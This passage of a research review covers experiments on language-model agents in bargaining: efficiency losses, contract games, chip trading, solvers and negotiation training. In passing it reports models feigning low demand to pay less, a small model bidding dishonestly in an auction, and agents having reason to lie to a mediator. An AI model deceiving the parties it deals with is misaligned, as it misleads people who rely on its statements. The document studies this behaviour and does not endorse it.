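The first part is what the model loses through poor inference. The second is what it loses because nobody could yet know the traits. The third is what it loses even when it knows everything. The table gives each part as a share of the gap, with the missing entries worked out from the fact that they add up to 100:

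| Model | Poor inference | Unavoidable uncertainty | Poor use of full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has a negative share because it did better than the reference strategy, which is only an approximation, once it knew its opponent's traits. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from learning its opponent's traits, so its problem was strategy. Opus 4.7 and Grok fell short because they lacked this information, and they made full use of it when they got it.

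The results probably differ from those of the car sale because knowing the seller's priorities on ten terms is harder to use than knowing the seller's lowest price. With the lowest price, a buyer only has to offer slightly more and wait, whereas with the priorities it has to work out which terms to exchange and in what proportion, and get the seller to agree to all of it. The two studies also used different models and gave them information of different precision, so comparing them can't establish whether this explanation is right.

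All 13 models earned less against versions of the simulator whose messages reflected their true stance than against otherwise similar versions that wrote neutral messages. The difference was between 0.009 and 0.063 of the available gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to friendly messages that led the models to concede too much and pushy ones that disrupted their negotiating. The models' beliefs about their opponent also did not improve over ten rounds, although they were seeing more of its behaviour.

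### When one side knows enough to find the best deal

In the experiments by Liang and Xu, one agent, the shop, has all the information it needs to identify an efficient contract. It buys goods from a manufacturer, and the two agree on a quantity q and a total payment T. Each unit costs the manufacturer 30 to make, and the shop sells it for 60. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. Only the shop knows which average is correct, and the manufacturer considers them equally likely.

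An extra unit brings in 60 if it sells and costs 30 either way, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The efficient quantity is therefore the average demand, 80 or 40, and the payment only divides the profit. The shop knows everything needed for this calculation. The manufacturer doesn't, but it can refuse any contract whose payment doesn't cover its costs.

In 2,160 of the study's 9,840 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played this game against a copy of itself for up to ten rounds. The other negotiations include matches between different models. Liang and Xu compared the models' play with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium that is almost fully efficient. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out an efficient equilibrium here because a contract is always worthwhile.

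| | Agreement | Share of possible profit | Average rounds | Deals that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 95.4% | 2.98 | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 | |

The share of 95.4 per cent is much higher than the 57 to 67 per cent in AgenticPay, but the task is also easier. Only one term affects the total, and small mistakes in that term reduce the total only slightly. With high demand, a contract for 74 units instead of 80 still yields about 98 per cent of the possible profit.

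Liang and Xu attribute 2.89 of the missing 4.56 percentage points to poor terms in otherwise sensible deals, 1.11 to failed negotiations and 0.56 to deals that lost one side money. A lack of information can't fully explain the poor terms, since the shop could have worked out the right quantity. Some may be deliberate, because a shop with high demand pays less if the manufacturer believes demand is low, but it has to order fewer units to keep up the pretence. Shops with high demand pretended in this way about ten times as often as shops with low demand, and their orders averaged 7 per cent below the efficient quantity.

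When a language model played the manufacturer and moved first, it proposed 60.5 units on average, halfway between the two efficient quantities. A contract for 60 units would waste about 17 per cent of the possible profit if demand were high and 38 per cent if it were low. In the equilibrium, a shop with high demand accepts the manufacturer's first offer and a shop with low demand refuses it, so the reply reveals the demand. The models instead found good quantities by trial and error. The strongest models took the most rounds and came closest to the full profit.

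Whether this delay matters depends on how much value each side loses per round, a figure the researchers gave the agents. After subtracting those losses, the models kept 66.2 per cent of the possible profit, compared with 96.4 per cent in equilibrium. A round between two models takes seconds, so in practice the loss would be large only if something slowed the rounds, such as a manager having to approve every offer.

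Nearly all of the contracts that lost one side money came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason before they answer. Both models had instructions to refuse such contracts, and a single line of code that checks the profit would have blocked those contracts.

### The same information with explicit search

A three-player trading game allows a comparison with agents that do search. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each player ten chips of each of two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. The players take turns proposing trades, for nine proposals in total. If both partners are willing to accept a trade, the computer picks one at random.

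The researchers ran the same games with 216 people, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a Bayesian agent. Each group had only one kind of player. The Bayesian agent starts with all the values the other players might have and drops those that don't fit the trades they accept or refuse. On its turn, it proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The models had the same information in their prompts.

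The benchmark is the highest total gain that leaves no player worse off than at the start. Calculating it requires full information, so no group could expect to reach it.

| | Share of the highest possible gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The ranges cover the three versions of the game. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o got 62 per cent and people got 59 per cent, a difference Qian and colleagues consider negligible. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, while the models often offered more, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the model usually accepted. These early trades used up chips that would have earned more later. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

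The Bayesian agents did 10 to 20 points better than GPT-4o with the same information by drawing the right conclusions from it and checking all the options, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The Bayesian agents' assumptions about the others were also exactly right, because they played only against other Bayesian agents. The language models might have done even worse against Bayesian agents, which would have exploited their generosity.

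The researchers also tried a prompt that made the models write several proposals and then choose among them, but this crude form of search hardly helped. AgenticPay tested a stronger version, in which Qwen3-VL simulated its opponent's replies to several candidate offers, and the score rose only from 24.5 to 25.9. A model that both writes and judges the candidates may repeat the same mistakes at both steps. None of these experiments was a clean test of search, which would give a model both sides' exact preference weights and compare its deals with and without a program that finds the best offer.

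### Solvers, structured offers and training

*ASTRA* (2025) describes an agent that uses a linear programming solver to search for offers. The model first estimates how fair and cooperative the other side has been. It then writes the choice of offer as a problem for the solver, which maximises a weighted sum under limits. Because its estimate of the other side's priorities may be wrong, the model runs the solver several times with different settings and keeps the best few offers. Finally, it picks one that suits its tactics and that the other side is likely to accept. The result still depends on the model's estimates of the other side and on whether the model holds out for the offer.

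A cheaper remedy is to restrict the conversation. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent values a unit of the first good at 2 and of the second at 1, and the other values them the opposite way round. If each takes the good it prefers, both get 200. If they split everything evenly, both get 150, which is 75 per cent of the highest total. The agents either talked freely or had to send their offers in a fixed format, with or without software that rejected messages that broke the rules. The table shows the average share of the highest total in completed deals, over 30 negotiations per case:

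| Model | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.753 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.761 | 0.835 | 0.828 |

With free conversation, both models did about as well as an even split. The fixed format closed about a third of the gap for the larger model and had almost no effect on the smaller one. It did help both models reach deals, which they did in every negotiation in that format. A deal with a total of 75 per cent isn't necessarily dominated, because the agents would also reach that total if one of them took everything. Both models are small, so the result may not carry over to stronger ones.

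Language models may not be honest even when the rules make honesty their best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which a bidder can't gain by bidding anything other than its true value. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, although the right bidder won every time.

Other researchers train models on the results of the models' own negotiations. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) explains why this is harder than training on mathematics problems. The conversation gets longer with every round, the opponent's behaviour changes, and the reward has to penalize bad deals even when the agent follows the rules.

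Training makes agents better at winning for themselves. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters gained more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both much larger. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training lowered a small model's opening offer as a buyer from 96 per cent of the most it would pay to 36 per cent. The share of its opening messages that gave away its limit or budget fell from 62 per cent to almost zero.

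Gains like these don't show that the deals are closer to the Pareto frontier, since in price haggling they come from the other side. The result may differ when there are several issues, as when the model in the same study negotiated a job as the worker. After training, it held on to the position, workplace and company it wanted and bargained over salary and holidays instead. The share of deals with the worker's preferred workplace rose from 39 per cent to about 70 per cent. Both sides could gain from this trade if the employer cared less about the workplace than about the salary, but if the employer cared just as much, the worker would only have taken a larger share. A reward based on the product of both sides' gains would distinguish these cases, unlike a reward for the agent's own utility, but a company may not want its agent to work for the other side.

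A language model can also act as the mediator. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a model that asks both parties about their interests and combines the answers, but never bargains for either party. The paper argues that models' weaknesses as bargainers therefore matter less. This fits the experiments above, in which models understood preferences well but traded badly. If both parties are open with the mediator, it has the information that each bargaining agent lacks, and a solver could search for a Pareto-optimal agreement. Agents that want a larger share still have the same reason to lie to it as to any other mediator.
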